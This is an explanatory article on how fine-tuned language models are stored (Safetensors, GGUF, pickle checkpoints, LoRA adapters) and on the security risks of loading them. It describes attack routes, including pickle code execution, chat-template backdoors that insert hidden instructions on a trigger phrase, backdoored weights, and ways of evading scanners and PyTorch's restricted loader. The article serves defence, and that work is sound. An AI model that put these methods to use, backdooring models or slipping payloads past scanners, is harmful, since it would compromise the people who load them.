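# Model weight and adapter files (GGUF, Safetensors, LoRA): how fine-tuned models are stored and served, and the security risks of loading them

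## What a fine-tuned model consists of on disk, and what happens when a program loads it

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and people share a model by sharing files that contain them. Most language models are now distributed in one of two formats, Safetensors and GGUF, though an older family of PyTorch files is still in use. LoRA adapters are usually far smaller, because they store only the changes that turn one model into another. An *artefact* is the file or set of files, in any format, in which someone distributes a trained model. Anyone with a free account can publish one, and the person who loads it gives a program on their own machine a stranger's data and, in some cases, a stranger's code.

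The weights are stored as *tensors*, which are named arrays of numbers, each with a shape and a number type. In Qwen2-7B, a model Alibaba released in 2024, one tensor in the first layer is a table of 3,584 by 3,584 numbers. The model multiplies its internal representation of each piece of text by this table as part of predicting the next piece. All the tensors together hold about 7.6 billion numbers, which take up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits each. *Quantisation* stores each number in fewer bits. Using around four bits per number reduces the total to 4 or 5 gigabytes but changes the values slightly.

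Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a narrower set of examples, such as a company's answered support tickets. It changes the values in the tensors but normally not their names or shapes, so a fine-tuned copy looks like the original on disk. The publisher can upload all the changed weights, another 15 gigabytes that anyone can load directly. Or the publisher can freeze the original weights and train a few small extra matrices, called a LoRA adapter, which the recipient's software later adds to the *base model*, the one from which fine-tuning began. An adapter downloads quickly, and dozens of them take up little space, but each works only with the right base model.

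### The files in a repository

People exchange artefacts on a *model hub*, a public site for sharing models. Hugging Face runs the main one, and has done since 2019 according to Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, several of whom work there. Each model on the hub has a *repository*, which is a folder with a version history. For a fine-tuned language model it typically looks like this:

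| File | What it holds | What the loading program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors`, often in numbered parts | The tensors, as raw numbers behind a short header | Copies them into the network |
| `pytorch_model.bin` (older repositories) | The tensors in a format built on pickle, Python's general object format, whose files are instructions that can call functions when read | Follows the instructions to rebuild the tensors |
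| `config.json` | The model family, the number of layers, the sizes of the tensors | Picks the matching code and lays out the network |
| `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens (word fragments) | Converts text to numbers and back |
| `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in `tokenizer_config.json` | The chat template | Runs it on every conversation |
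| Python files (optional) | Code for a design that the standard libraries lack | Runs it, if the user has allowed that |
| `adapter_model.safetensors`, `adapter_config.json` | A LoRA adapter, in place of full weights | Adds it to a base model |

The *chat template* is a small program, usually written in a language called Jinja2, that inserts special markers between the speakers in a conversation. A language model continues a single run of text, and only these markers separate the speakers. The model works well only if they match the markers the developers used in training. Jinja2 has conditions, loops and string operations, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that templates rely on these for ordinary features such as tool calls and reasoning modes. Templates are therefore executable, though the paper adds that users generally take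 them for a formatting layer.

In a GGUF repository, by contrast, a single file holds the weights, usually quantised, along with the architecture settings, tokenizer and chat template. Users have only one file to download, but they are less likely to read the template because it is inside a binary file of several gigabytes rather than a text file.

### One load, step by step

A *serving engine* is the program that loads a model and answers requests. vLLM is a widely used one for servers with graphics processors. Its *Integration with Hugging Face* describes what happens when a user runs one command that names Qwen2-7B.

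vLLM starts with `config.json`. If the name matches a folder on the local disk, vLLM reads the file from there. Otherwise it looks in the cache of earlier downloads, and failing that it fetches the file from the hub. The file is JSON, plain text with named fields, and vLLM turns it into a dictionary in memory. This is a simple case of *deserialisation*, turning stored bytes back into objects in a program's memory. JSON can express numbers, text and lists of them, and has no way to express an instruction, so up to this point the publisher has supplied nothing that runs.

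Next, vLLM needs code that fits the model. The `model_type` field selects a configuration class, a piece of Python that lists the settings for one family of models. vLLM supports many types directly and passes the rest to Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. If Transformers has no match either, it checks the `auto_map` field, which can point to a Python file in the model's own repository. Importing that file runs whatever code it contains, so vLLM allows this only when the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. Qwen2-7B doesn't need this step because the libraries already contain its code.

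The program then reads the `architectures` field to determine which network to build. For Qwen2-7B, the field contains `Qwen2ForCausalLM`, which vLLM looks up in a registry of the model architectures it implements. The matching class creates the layers in the sizes given in `config.json`, but their weights have not been loaded yet.

The tokenizer comes from the same repository unless the user names a different one. For the weights, vLLM looks for Safetensors files and falls back to PyTorch's `.bin` format if there are none. According to vLLM's reference page on loading options, it normally memory-maps Safetensors files, so the operating system treats the file as if it were already in memory and reads each part when the program accesses it. The loader uses each tensor's name to find its place in the network and copies the values there.

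Because of that fallback, when a user leaves the setting alone, the publisher chooses the format by uploading only one kind of file. That choice also determines which reader runs on the user's machine. How much harm a hostile `.bin` file can do depends on how tightly the reader restricts pickle.

When the first prompt arrives, the engine formats the conversation with the chat template, the tokenizer turns the resulting text into numbers, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The engine picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The engine uses `config.json` only while loading the model, but it runs the chat template on every request.

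### Which engine reads which format

SGLang, another engine for graphics-processor servers, loads Safetensors files by default and falls back to `.bin` files if there are none, as vLLM does. SGLang's *Model Loading* also lists GGUF among the built-in formats, and SGLang selects it automatically when the model's path ends in `.gguf`. vLLM has moved its GGUF support from the main program to a separate plugin, and vLLM's *GGUF* describes that support as "highly experimental". The same page recommends taking the tokenizer from the base model's repository, because converting the one inside the GGUF file is slow and unstable. A served model can therefore use files from two repositories with different publishers.

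GGUF is the native format of llama.cpp, an engine written in C and C++ that runs models on ordinary computers without Python. Hugging Face's *llama.cpp* gives a script that converts Transformers models to GGUF before llama.cpp loads them. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, can import either a folder of Safetensors weights or a GGUF file, according to its import guide, although the user has to quantise a GGUF model with another tool first. Transformers can also open GGUF files. It expands the quantised numbers to 32 bits each so that people can train the model further, as Hugging Face's *GGUF* explains.

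In practice, the choice of format depends on the setting. When vLLM (2025) announced that Docker's model-running tool would support its engine, it paired GGUF and llama.cpp with local prototyping, and Safetensors and vLLM with production. The same fine-tuned model therefore often exists in several versions that different people have converted, and someone can change the model at each conversion.

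### Four routes by which a file can do harm

The loading sequence gives a publisher four ways to hurt the person who loads the file.

A model's files can make the program that loads them run code. A Python file referenced by `auto_map` does this by design, and a pickle-based *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model's weights, sometimes with training state) can do it too. When the code is an attacker's, security researchers call this *remote code execution*. The code runs on the victim's machine with the victim's permissions, so it can read any password or key that the victim can read. The damage may be done before the model receives its first prompt.

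A binary model file can corrupt the memory of the program that parses it. Such a file contains many sizes and positions, such as the number of entries in a tensor or the byte where its data begins. If a parser written in C or C++ uses one of these numbers without checking it, the parser may read or write outside the memory it set aside. Often the program crashes, but a carefully built file can sometimes exploit the same mistake to run code. The format has no feature for running code, so the fix is to repair the parser.

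The third route is through the text that the model reads. Fogel and colleagues altered chat templates so that a chosen phrase in the user's message made the template insert a hidden instruction ahead of anything the service's operator had written. Without the phrase, the altered template produced exactly the same text as the original. This is a *backdoor*, behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen condition, the *trigger*, is met. The attack leaves the weights unchanged and relies on the model following instructions, as it learned to do.

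Finally, the weights themselves can make the model misbehave. Fogel and colleagues list earlier research that planted backdoors through poisoned training data, direct edits to the parameters and targeted fine-tuning. Such a file is correctly formatted, its billions of values look plausible to anyone who inspects them, and loading it involves only copying and multiplying numbers.

An attacker can use a single component, such as the chat template, in more than one way. llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, once rendered chat templates without a sandbox, so a template in a downloaded file could run code on the host. This flaw is CVE-2024-34359. A *CVE* is the public identifier of a known software vulnerability, consisting of a year and a serial number. Many CVEs also have a *CVSS* score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and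 how much damage follows. Sandboxing prevents code execution in this case, but Fogel and colleagues stress that an attacker can still use a template that only inserts text against a fully patched program, because inserting text is a template's normal function.

The example also shows a limit of the CVE system, which suits faults in programs, where a vendor can name the affected versions and release a fixed one. A poisoned template or a set of backdoored weights is a harmful file loaded by a program that works correctly, so there is usually no version to patch. A list of CVEs will therefore tend to understate the third and fourth routes.

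### Attacker, victim and the scale of sharing

On all four routes, the attacker is anyone who can publish an artefact or alter one that other people download. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's machine or a way to send prompts to the running model. In the attack Fogel and colleagues studied, the attacker takes someone else's GGUF file, swaps the template and uploads the result. They consider the need for training access a drawback of poisoning the weights instead. But for an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and republishes it under a new name, that access takes computing time and requires nobody's permission.

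The victim loads the model in the ordinary way. People have good reasons to download models from strangers, because original developers typically release full-precision weights and volunteers make most of the quantised GGUF files that people run. Fogel and colleagues observe that users treat a high download count as an informal sign of safety. However, a repository can change after users have come to trust it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two models whose publisher made the chat templates malicious only days after uploading the files.

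Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, which is consistent with the 3,192,960 shown on the site's *Models* page in late October. The number had risen from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer report. Many of these models are modified versions of others. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), which covers the autumn report, gives more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Rai (2026) gave a figure above 300,000 for Qwen derivatives in August, so the two figures must measure different things.

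Very few of these repositories are widely downloaded. In the summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A hostile upload under an unknown name will probably reach almost no one, and an attacker gains far more by imitating or taking over a popular repository. Düzgün scanned the entire hub and found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads, some of which may be repeats by the same person. Düzgün also wrote the detection tool that the article promotes. The attacks reported in the article all work through GGUF templates, in some cases with a program hidden at the end of the file. The scan therefore gives a minimum of five for that kind of attack, and no estimate of how many repositories hold backdoored weights.

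## Pickle checkpoints and the code they can run

PyTorch is the Python library that most developers use to train neural networks. Before Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022, people mostly shared models as PyTorch checkpoints, which end in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`. `torch.save` writes these files and `torch.load` reads them, and both use pickle by default, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains.

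Since PyTorch 1.6, `torch.save` has written each checkpoint as an uncompressed zip archive. Nearly all of the bytes are in a folder called `data`, which holds the raw numbers in blocks called *storages*, with one file per storage. The pickle is a much smaller file, `data.pkl`. It describes the saved object, usually a *state dict*, which is a table that maps each tensor's name to the tensor. Several tensors can share a storage, so the pickle also records which storage each tensor uses and how large that storage is. An attacker can add code to a checkpoint by changing only `data.pkl`, which leaves the weights intact and the model still working.

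### The pickle machine

A pickle file consists of instructions for a simple virtual machine, which Python's `pickle` module implements. According to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), the machine keeps a stack of objects, and each instruction adds something to the top or takes something off. When the program ends, Python receives the object on top.

Many of the instructions only create plain values, such as a number or a piece of text. The security problem comes from two others. One takes the name of a function or class, imports it from the Python library that contains it, and puts it on the stack. The other calls a function that is already on the stack. A harmless file that uses both might look like this:

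| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL`, with the name `math sqrt` | Imports the square-root function from Python's `math` library | `sqrt` |
| `BININT1`, with the value 16 | Adds the number 16 | `sqrt`, 16 |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the number as a list of arguments | `sqrt`, (16) |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function with those arguments and keeps the answer | 4.0 |
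| `STOP` | Ends the program and returns the top object | empty |

The number 4 appears nowhere in the file. Python obtains it by running `math.sqrt` while it reads.

Pickle has these instructions so that it can store almost any Python object, including types its designers didn't anticipate. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and some arguments. When a program saves an object of that class, `pickle` writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, and a program that loads the file calls the function to rebuild the object. Loading an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint requires importing and calling PyTorch's own functions to rebuild the tensors, so a loader that blocked every import and call couldn't load any of these checkpoints.

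An attack uses the same instructions but names a different function. Python's standard library includes functions that run a line of text as an operating system command, and the pickle machine imports and calls one of those exactly as it does `math.sqrt`. The call happens while `torch.load` is still reading the file. The remaining instructions can then rebuild the real state dict, so the victim gets a working model and may notice nothing.

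Kellas and colleagues cite reports of malicious models on Hugging Face that recorded details of the victim's system, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Warnings about untrusted pickles go back to 2011, years before PyTorch existed.

### How much pickle is still in use

Kellas and colleagues counted model formats on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, in repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last count, in March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained at least one pickle model. 21% of models existed only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. More than 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

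Repositories with a pickle model had over 2.1 billion monthly downloads in total, but that figure overstates how often people load pickles. About 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered Safetensors, which engines such as vLLM load when both formats are available. Repositories with only pickle models had over 400 million. The count is also more than a year and a half old, although monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising when it ended.

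Large language models have moved further from pickle than other kinds of model. Kellas and colleagues found that Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released as Safetensors. People who fine-tuned those models sometimes uploaded their training settings as an extra pickle file. A serving engine doesn't need that file to answer requests, but anyone who loads it to see how the model was trained runs the pickle machine on it.

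### PyTorch's restricted loader

In November 2022, PyTorch 1.13 added a `weights_only` option to `torch.load`. With the option on, PyTorch replaces Python's general pickle reader with its own, which accepts only the names on a short list. The reason given in the commit message, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, is that the default reader allows arbitrary code execution.

This kind of list is an *allowlist*, because the reader rejects everything that is not on it. Comments in PyTorch's source code give the main entries: the functions that rebuild tensors, the class for model parameters, and `Counter` and `OrderedDict`, two container types from Python's standard library. The restricted reader also never imports a library just because a file names it. The square-root file in the table above would fail to load even though `math.sqrt` is harmless, because the reader checks only whether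 a function is on the list.

The `weights_only` option was off by default for more than two years, until PyTorch 2.6 (2025) turned it on by default. Before that release, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki wrote in *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies* that plain state dicts would load as before, but files containing a whole saved model object would fail. Arrays from NumPy, Python's main numerical library, and custom tensor types would need the user's permission.

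When the restricted reader refuses a file, the error message tells the user to either turn the restriction off or add the missing name to the list of allowed names. The message includes a warning to do either only if the file comes from a trusted source, but a user who wants the model to load has an incentive to turn the restriction off anyway. An administrator can prevent this by setting an environment variable that forces every call to `torch.load` to use the restricted reader, overriding the program's own setting.

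How often the restricted loader refuses a file depends on the kind of model. Kellas and colleagues traced the imports in 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them, or 15.4%, had at least one model that the default list would block. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tried the restricted loader on 3,000 popular text-generation models and had only 54 refusals, under 2%. A language model's checkpoint is usually a plain state dict, whereas libraries for image recognition or speech often save objects of their own classes. Someone who loads fine-tuned language models can therefore leave the restriction on and rarely have a model refused.

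The setting also protects users only if their software leaves it on. Flair, a text analysis library, saves classes that are not on PyTorch's list, so its maintainers turned the restriction off in flair's loading function. This overrides PyTorch's default for anyone who loads a model through flair. Other libraries have had their own loading flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw, announced in July, that let a checkpoint run code in a widely used image library. The flaw was fixed in version 1.0.26.

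### A separate allowlist for each library

PyTorch uses the same list for all users, so it contains only what nearly all of them need. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to derive a longer list for each library from that library's source code. They reasoned that a benign file only rebuilds an object of a class that the library defines. The class definition shows which other kinds of object it can contain, so any name not needed to rebuild the object or its contents should not be in the file.

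The analysis starts from the model's class and keeps a queue of classes still to examine. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and queues the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the class itself and queues its subclasses and the types of all its attributes. When the queue is empty, the analysis has produced a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For the flair library, the first has 1,186 entries and the second has 62. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library and only has to be repeated when the library changes.

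Python programs can attach new attributes to an object at any time, so a saved object can contain things that the source code doesn't show. PickleBall therefore puts a placeholder on the stack for each unlisted import and raises an error only if something later tries to use the placeholder. Flair models often contain leftover data about their training that isn't used for prediction, and the placeholders let those models load.

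In the main test, Kellas and colleagues used 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Other researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team built the remaining two. PickleBall correctly loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), while PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 157 (62.3%). Both blocked every malicious model.

PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models, none of which load with PyTorch's default list, but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library where many files use inconsistent names for the same classes. Five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes before PickleBall could analyze their source code. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, but these were ordinary malware, which calls blatantly dangerous functions. None contained an attack assembled from functions that PickleBall permits. Kellas and colleagues know of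 no such attack but leave open whether one is possible.

### Flaws in the restricted loader

An allowlist protects a user only if every file must pass through it and the program that applies it has no serious bugs. PyTorch's loader has not always required files to pass through its allowlist, and the code that applies the allowlist has had serious bugs.

The first failure became public in April 2025 as CVE-2025-32434. According to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, loading a file in any PyTorch version before 2.6.0 could run an attacker's code even with `weights_only` on. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch's security policy had described the setting as secure "to our knowledge", so people who had followed the official advice were also exposed.

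Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found the flaw. Zhou and Song (2025) explained it in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference. Even with the restriction turned on, `torch.load` accepted TorchScript files as well as pickle checkpoints. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. A separate engine inside PyTorch runs these programs, so a list of permitted pickle names did not limit what they did.

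Version 2.6.0 fixed this flaw and turned the restriction on by default. Fedora, a Linux distribution, backported a fix to version 2.5.1. Its patch includes one of the changes, which makes `torch.load` reject checkpoints in the format PyTorch used before zip archives when the restriction is on. The patch doesn't change how TorchScript files are handled, so it alone doesn't explain how version 2.6.0 closed the route that Zhou and Song described.

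In January 2026 Zhou received credit for a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, with a score of 8.8. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the restricted reader omitted two checks. It let a file use the instruction for adding dictionary entries on objects that were not dictionaries, and it did not compare the pickle's declared size for a storage with the amount of data in the archive. Either mistake could corrupt the program's memory and might let an attacker run code without using a forbidden function. Version 2.10.0 fixed both.

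Three months later, the security company Cato Networks published what looks like a very similar finding. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, describes a checkpoint whose pickle specifies a large tensor but whose data file is tiny. PyTorch sets aside a small block of memory but treats the tensor as having the specified size, so the program can read and write far beyond the end of the block. Cherny says this leads to code execution but explains only the overflow, not the steps that follow it.

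Cato reported the problem to PyTorch on 23 December 2025. PyTorch closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after the advisory for CVE-2026-24747 came out. Cherny gives no CVE number, affected versions or fix. Neither side has published enough to show whether the two accounts describe one flaw that two people found independently, or whether Cherny found a variant that version 2.10.0 does not stop.

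Closing the report is at least consistent with PyTorch's documentation, which was changed in October 2025 to describe what the restriction does not cover. The restriction does not protect against files that crash the program or exhaust its memory. The developers try to prevent memory corruption but say that it "might still be possible". A file can also load normally but produce an object that causes damage when the user's own code uses it later. One example is a sparse tensor, which stores only nonzero values and their positions. If a position lies outside the tensor, a later calculation may read or write the wrong part of memory.

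PyTorch has since dealt with that last case. According to PyTorch's *torch.load*, the restricted loader now always checks the positions in sparse tensors, which somewhat slows the loading of large files. The same page begins with the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source." The developers now present the setting as leaving an attacker with fewer options, and no longer as making a stranger's checkpoint safe. Researchers are still finding ways around it. According to the newsletter Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*, presenters at Black Hat Asia 2026 again used TorchScript files to reach a memory flaw despite the setting.

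### Scanning files before anyone loads them

A scanner examines a checkpoint before it is loaded, so a model hub can check an upload once for everyone who might download it. Most scanners disassemble the pickle, listing its instructions without running them, and then look at the names it would import.

PickleScan and ModelScan, two open-source scanners, compare those names with a blocklist of functions that their developers consider dangerous. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags any name that isn't on it. It also examines how the results of one instruction feed into others. ModelTracer, by Casey and colleagues, uses dynamic analysis. It loads the model and records the requests that the program makes to the operating system, such as starting another program or opening a network connection. This takes more computing time and requires an isolated machine,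 because any malicious code in the file will run.

Hugging Face runs five scanners on uploads, according to Pradhan and colleagues. Two come from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. ClamAV and VirusTotal look for general malware, and Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan combines a blocklist with an allowlist. The results appear beside the files on the model's page. Kellas and colleagues describe a flair model with over a million downloads for which Hugging Face marked several imports as suspicious. They had to go through the model's operations by hand and then read flair's source code to find out that it was harmless. Few users will do that for every warning, and someone who downloads models with a script never sees the page.

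Two surveys have used tools like these to estimate how many malicious models are on Hugging Face. Pradhan and colleagues report that in one, a detector called MalHug found 91 among about 760,000 models (roughly one in 8,400), and in the other, ModelTracer found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). The tools and samples differed, so the gap between the two rates is weak evidence of whether the problem is growing. Both totals are minimums. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelTracer on their 84 malicious models, it missed 40, mainly because it doesn't count reading and writing files as a sign of malice.

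### Why a blocklist is always incomplete

Pradhan and colleagues ran five tools, including PyTorch's restricted loader, on several collections of models. The table shows how many files each tool flagged or refused.

| Tool | Method | 85 models from MalHug | 57 models from PickleCloak | 1,000 models using functions from public packages | 3,000 benign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 84 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
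| ModelScan | Blocklist | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist and data-flow analysis | 85 | 57 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| `weights_only` | Allowlist, applied on loading | 85 | 57 | 1,000 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic analysis | 63 | 45 | 907 | 0 |

The MalHug models are real malware from Hugging Face, and most of them call functions that every scanner developer knows. Each blocklist caught all but one. The PickleCloak models use less familiar functions that can also run code, which researchers found by searching popular libraries. PickleScan caught seven of those models and ModelScan caught none. Pradhan and colleagues made the files in the next column using functions from twenty packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Neither blocklist caught any of these files.

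Adding the missing names to a blocklist would help only until someone found others. A complete blocklist would have to contain every function that can run code in every library a victim might have installed, and anyone can publish a new package on PyPI. Many functions are dangerous only indirectly, because they open a second file or treat text as a program. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* calls such a list impossible in practice. To demonstrate this, the company uploaded a malicious pickle that the scanners on Hugging Face did not flag.

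ModelScan's errors in the PickleBall tests show the same limits. Of the nine malicious files it missed, five used functions that were not on its list. Three brought in more content only when the file ran, which ModelScan cannot follow because it never runs the file. The ninth had its payload beyond the point where ModelScan stopped reading. ModelScan also wrongly flagged 16 of the 252 benign models.

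Dynamic analysis partly avoids this problem because a payload has to make requests to the operating system whichever function it uses. That is why ModelTracer caught most of the files that the blocklists missed. But ModelTracer itself relies on a list of suspicious requests, and Pradhan and colleagues found that it missed payloads that only read a file and displayed its contents. Malicious code can also evade dynamic analysis by doing nothing when it detects that it is running on an analyst's machine.

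Fickling's allowlist has the opposite weakness and can reject clean files. Trail of Bits allows a function only if it does not run code or lead to code running, read or change the attributes of other objects, give access to further Python objects, or start another round of deserialisation. The company built the list from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

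That seems to conflict with the table, where Fickling flagged 94% of benign models, but the two teams used different parts of the program. Trail of Bits measured a feature designed for machine-learning files, while Pradhan and colleagues used a more general safety analysis, whose list lacked several names that PyTorch's own loader permits. After adding those names, the second team still got warnings on 2,374 of the 3,000, nearly all at a lower level of severity. Users have little reason to act on a warning that appears on most harmless files, so anyone who installs Fickling needs to know which of its checks they are running.

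### What an allowlist assumes about Python

An allowlist permits code by name, and the local Python installation determines what code each name refers to. PyTorch's list includes `OrderedDict` because a state dict is normally an `OrderedDict`, which is a harmless container in an untampered copy of Python. If someone has replaced the library that contains it, the allowlist permits the replacement code because the name is the same.

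The strongest of the three attacks in *ShadowPickle* exploits this. The attacker publishes a checkpoint with a Python package and instructs users, on the model's page, to install the package first. Installing it replaces part of the standard library. The checkpoint then uses only names that the list permits, so the restricted loader accepts it. In the other two attacks, the checkpoint calls a function from a public package or from a Python file that comes with the model. These attacks work only if the victim turns off `weights_only`.

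Pradhan and colleagues put the strongest attack into 1,000 working models and report an evasion rate of 63%, averaged over the five tools in the table. PickleScan and ModelScan missed all 1,000 models. Fickling flagged all 1,000, but it flags nearly everything. ModelTracer flagged 821. PyTorch's restricted loader refused 39, but only because the added instructions accidentally clashed with the way those files ended, and it refused none after the team adjusted the files.

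The paper's ten scanners include the five on Hugging Face, which the team tested with a few sample uploads to avoid flooding the site with malware. All five failed to flag the basic version of the strongest attack. Hugging Face's own scanner marked samples of the other two attacks as suspicious because they used names outside its allowlist. Of the four model hubs the paper says the attacks evade, only Hugging Face scanned the uploads. OpenCSG, a Chinese hub, has a scanner but did not run it on them, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models.

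The attack also requires a lot of the victim, who has to install a hostile package. An attacker who can persuade a user to do that can usually run code on the user's machine immediately, without involving a model. Splitting the attack between the package and the checkpoint helps conceal it, because a scan of the checkpoint finds only ordinary names. Some repositories do tell users to install packages, but among the 3,000 most popular text-generation models, Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 with a requirements file, the usual list of packages to install. Such a request is unusual enough for a language model to warrant scrutiny.

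They also wrote a fix for the restricted loader. Before it trusts a name from the standard library, the loader checks that the code comes from Python's own installation folder and not from the folder for third-party packages. With that check, it refused all 1,000 models, and the number of benign models it refused stayed at 54. The check detects only this one way of tampering with Python, and the team tested it only against their own attack.

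## LoRA adapters and how many are served from one base model

Microsoft researchers introduced LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in 2021, when models were becoming too large to store a full copy for every task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) worked with GPT-3, whose weights take up 350 gigabytes. A hundred full fine-tuned copies would take up about 35 terabytes. With LoRA, each fine-tuned version needs only about 35 megabytes on top of the shared base model, so a hundred versions and the base model would fit in about 354 gigabytes.

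### The update

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and fine-tuning changes each matrix by some amount. Hu and colleagues guessed that this change is much simpler than the matrix itself, so that the product of two thin matrices can stand in for it. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The person training the adapter chooses r, which is called the *rank*. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the base model.

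A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank r = 16, the LoRA matrices A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original.

The constant α controls the strength of the adapter. The program multiplies BA by α/r before adding it, so with r = 16 and α = 32, it doubles BA. Dividing by r reduces the need to retune other training settings when trying a different rank. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and kept it there.

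Their 35-megabyte adapter had a rank of 4 and changed only two of the matrices in each layer. People now usually train larger ones. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the configuration files of 7,051 public adapters for seven popular base models. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters changed all seven main matrices in each layer. For a base model with 8 billion weights, the median adapter file was 160 mebibytes, about 1% of the size of the base model at 16 bits. Most of these files store each number in 32 bits, so they are about twice as large on disk as in a graphics processor's memory.

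### What the adapter files contain

Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes the files written by PEFT, its library for training adapters. PEFT saves the matrices in `adapter_model.safetensors` or in `adapter_model.bin`, the older pickle version. For example, a tensor whose name ends in `layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight` is the A matrix for the query weights in the first layer.

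The second file, `adapter_config.json`, holds the settings, including the rank, α and the list of matrices to change. Anyone who edits α makes the fine-tuning stronger or weaker without changing the weights file, so a checksum of that file alone would not reveal the edit.

llama.cpp uses adapters in GGUF form. Its conversion script takes the two PEFT files and writes a single GGUF file with the A and B matrices as tensors and α in the metadata. The base model stays in a separate GGUF file. The manual page that Debian, a Linux distribution, publishes for llama.cpp's server lists a `--lora` option for the adapter's path, which the user can repeat to load several adapters.

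An adapter is only loosely tied to its base model. The PEFT configuration has optional fields for the base model's name and revision, but neither holds a checksum of the base weights. A valid file needs only the adapter type and the list of matrices, and the revision is empty in Hugging Face's example. The loading program relies on matching tensor names and shapes. This check stops an adapter from being attached to a model of a different size, but fine-tuned copies of one model normally share all their names and shapes, so an adapter for any of them will load on the others without an error.

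### When the base model is a different one

Training finds a BA that works when added to one W. Adding it to another W gives weights that nobody has trained or tested. The more the two base models differ, the worse the results should be. An adapter may work tolerably on a lightly fine-tuned relative of its base model, but it will probably produce nonsense on an unrelated model with the same shape. Ollama's import guide warns that results will be erratic if the adapter is used with a different base model from the one it was created with.

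An adapter can also fail silently on the right base model. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, and adapters for these models come in two layouts. One stores separate matrices for each expert, and the other stacks all the experts in one tensor. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that a server can accept both, but the operator has to declare each adapter's layout and vLLM does not check the file. If the declaration is wrong, the adapter loads normally and the model produces garbage.

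The most common mismatch is probably quantisation, where someone trains an adapter on a base model with 16-bit weights and someone else serves it on a 4-bit or 8-bit version. If the engine keeps the adapter separate, A and B keep their precision, and the base model has the same rounding errors as it would without an adapter. The output still differs slightly from the output during training. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) traces the difference between a 16-bit trainer and an 8-bit engine to rounded weights, rounded intermediate values and differences in the GPU programs. In reinforcement learning, where the model is trained on text that the engine generates, existing systems have to correct for this difference.

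Merging an adapter into weights that are already quantised can do more harm. Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.01 and one weight is 0.05. If the adapter adds 0.003, the result of 0.053 rounds back to 0.05, and the fine-tuning has no effect on that weight. Rounding removes any change smaller than half the step between storable values. Fine-tuning often makes small changes, and Tran and Yu point out that rounding can erase a fine-tune.

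### Merging an adapter or keeping it separate

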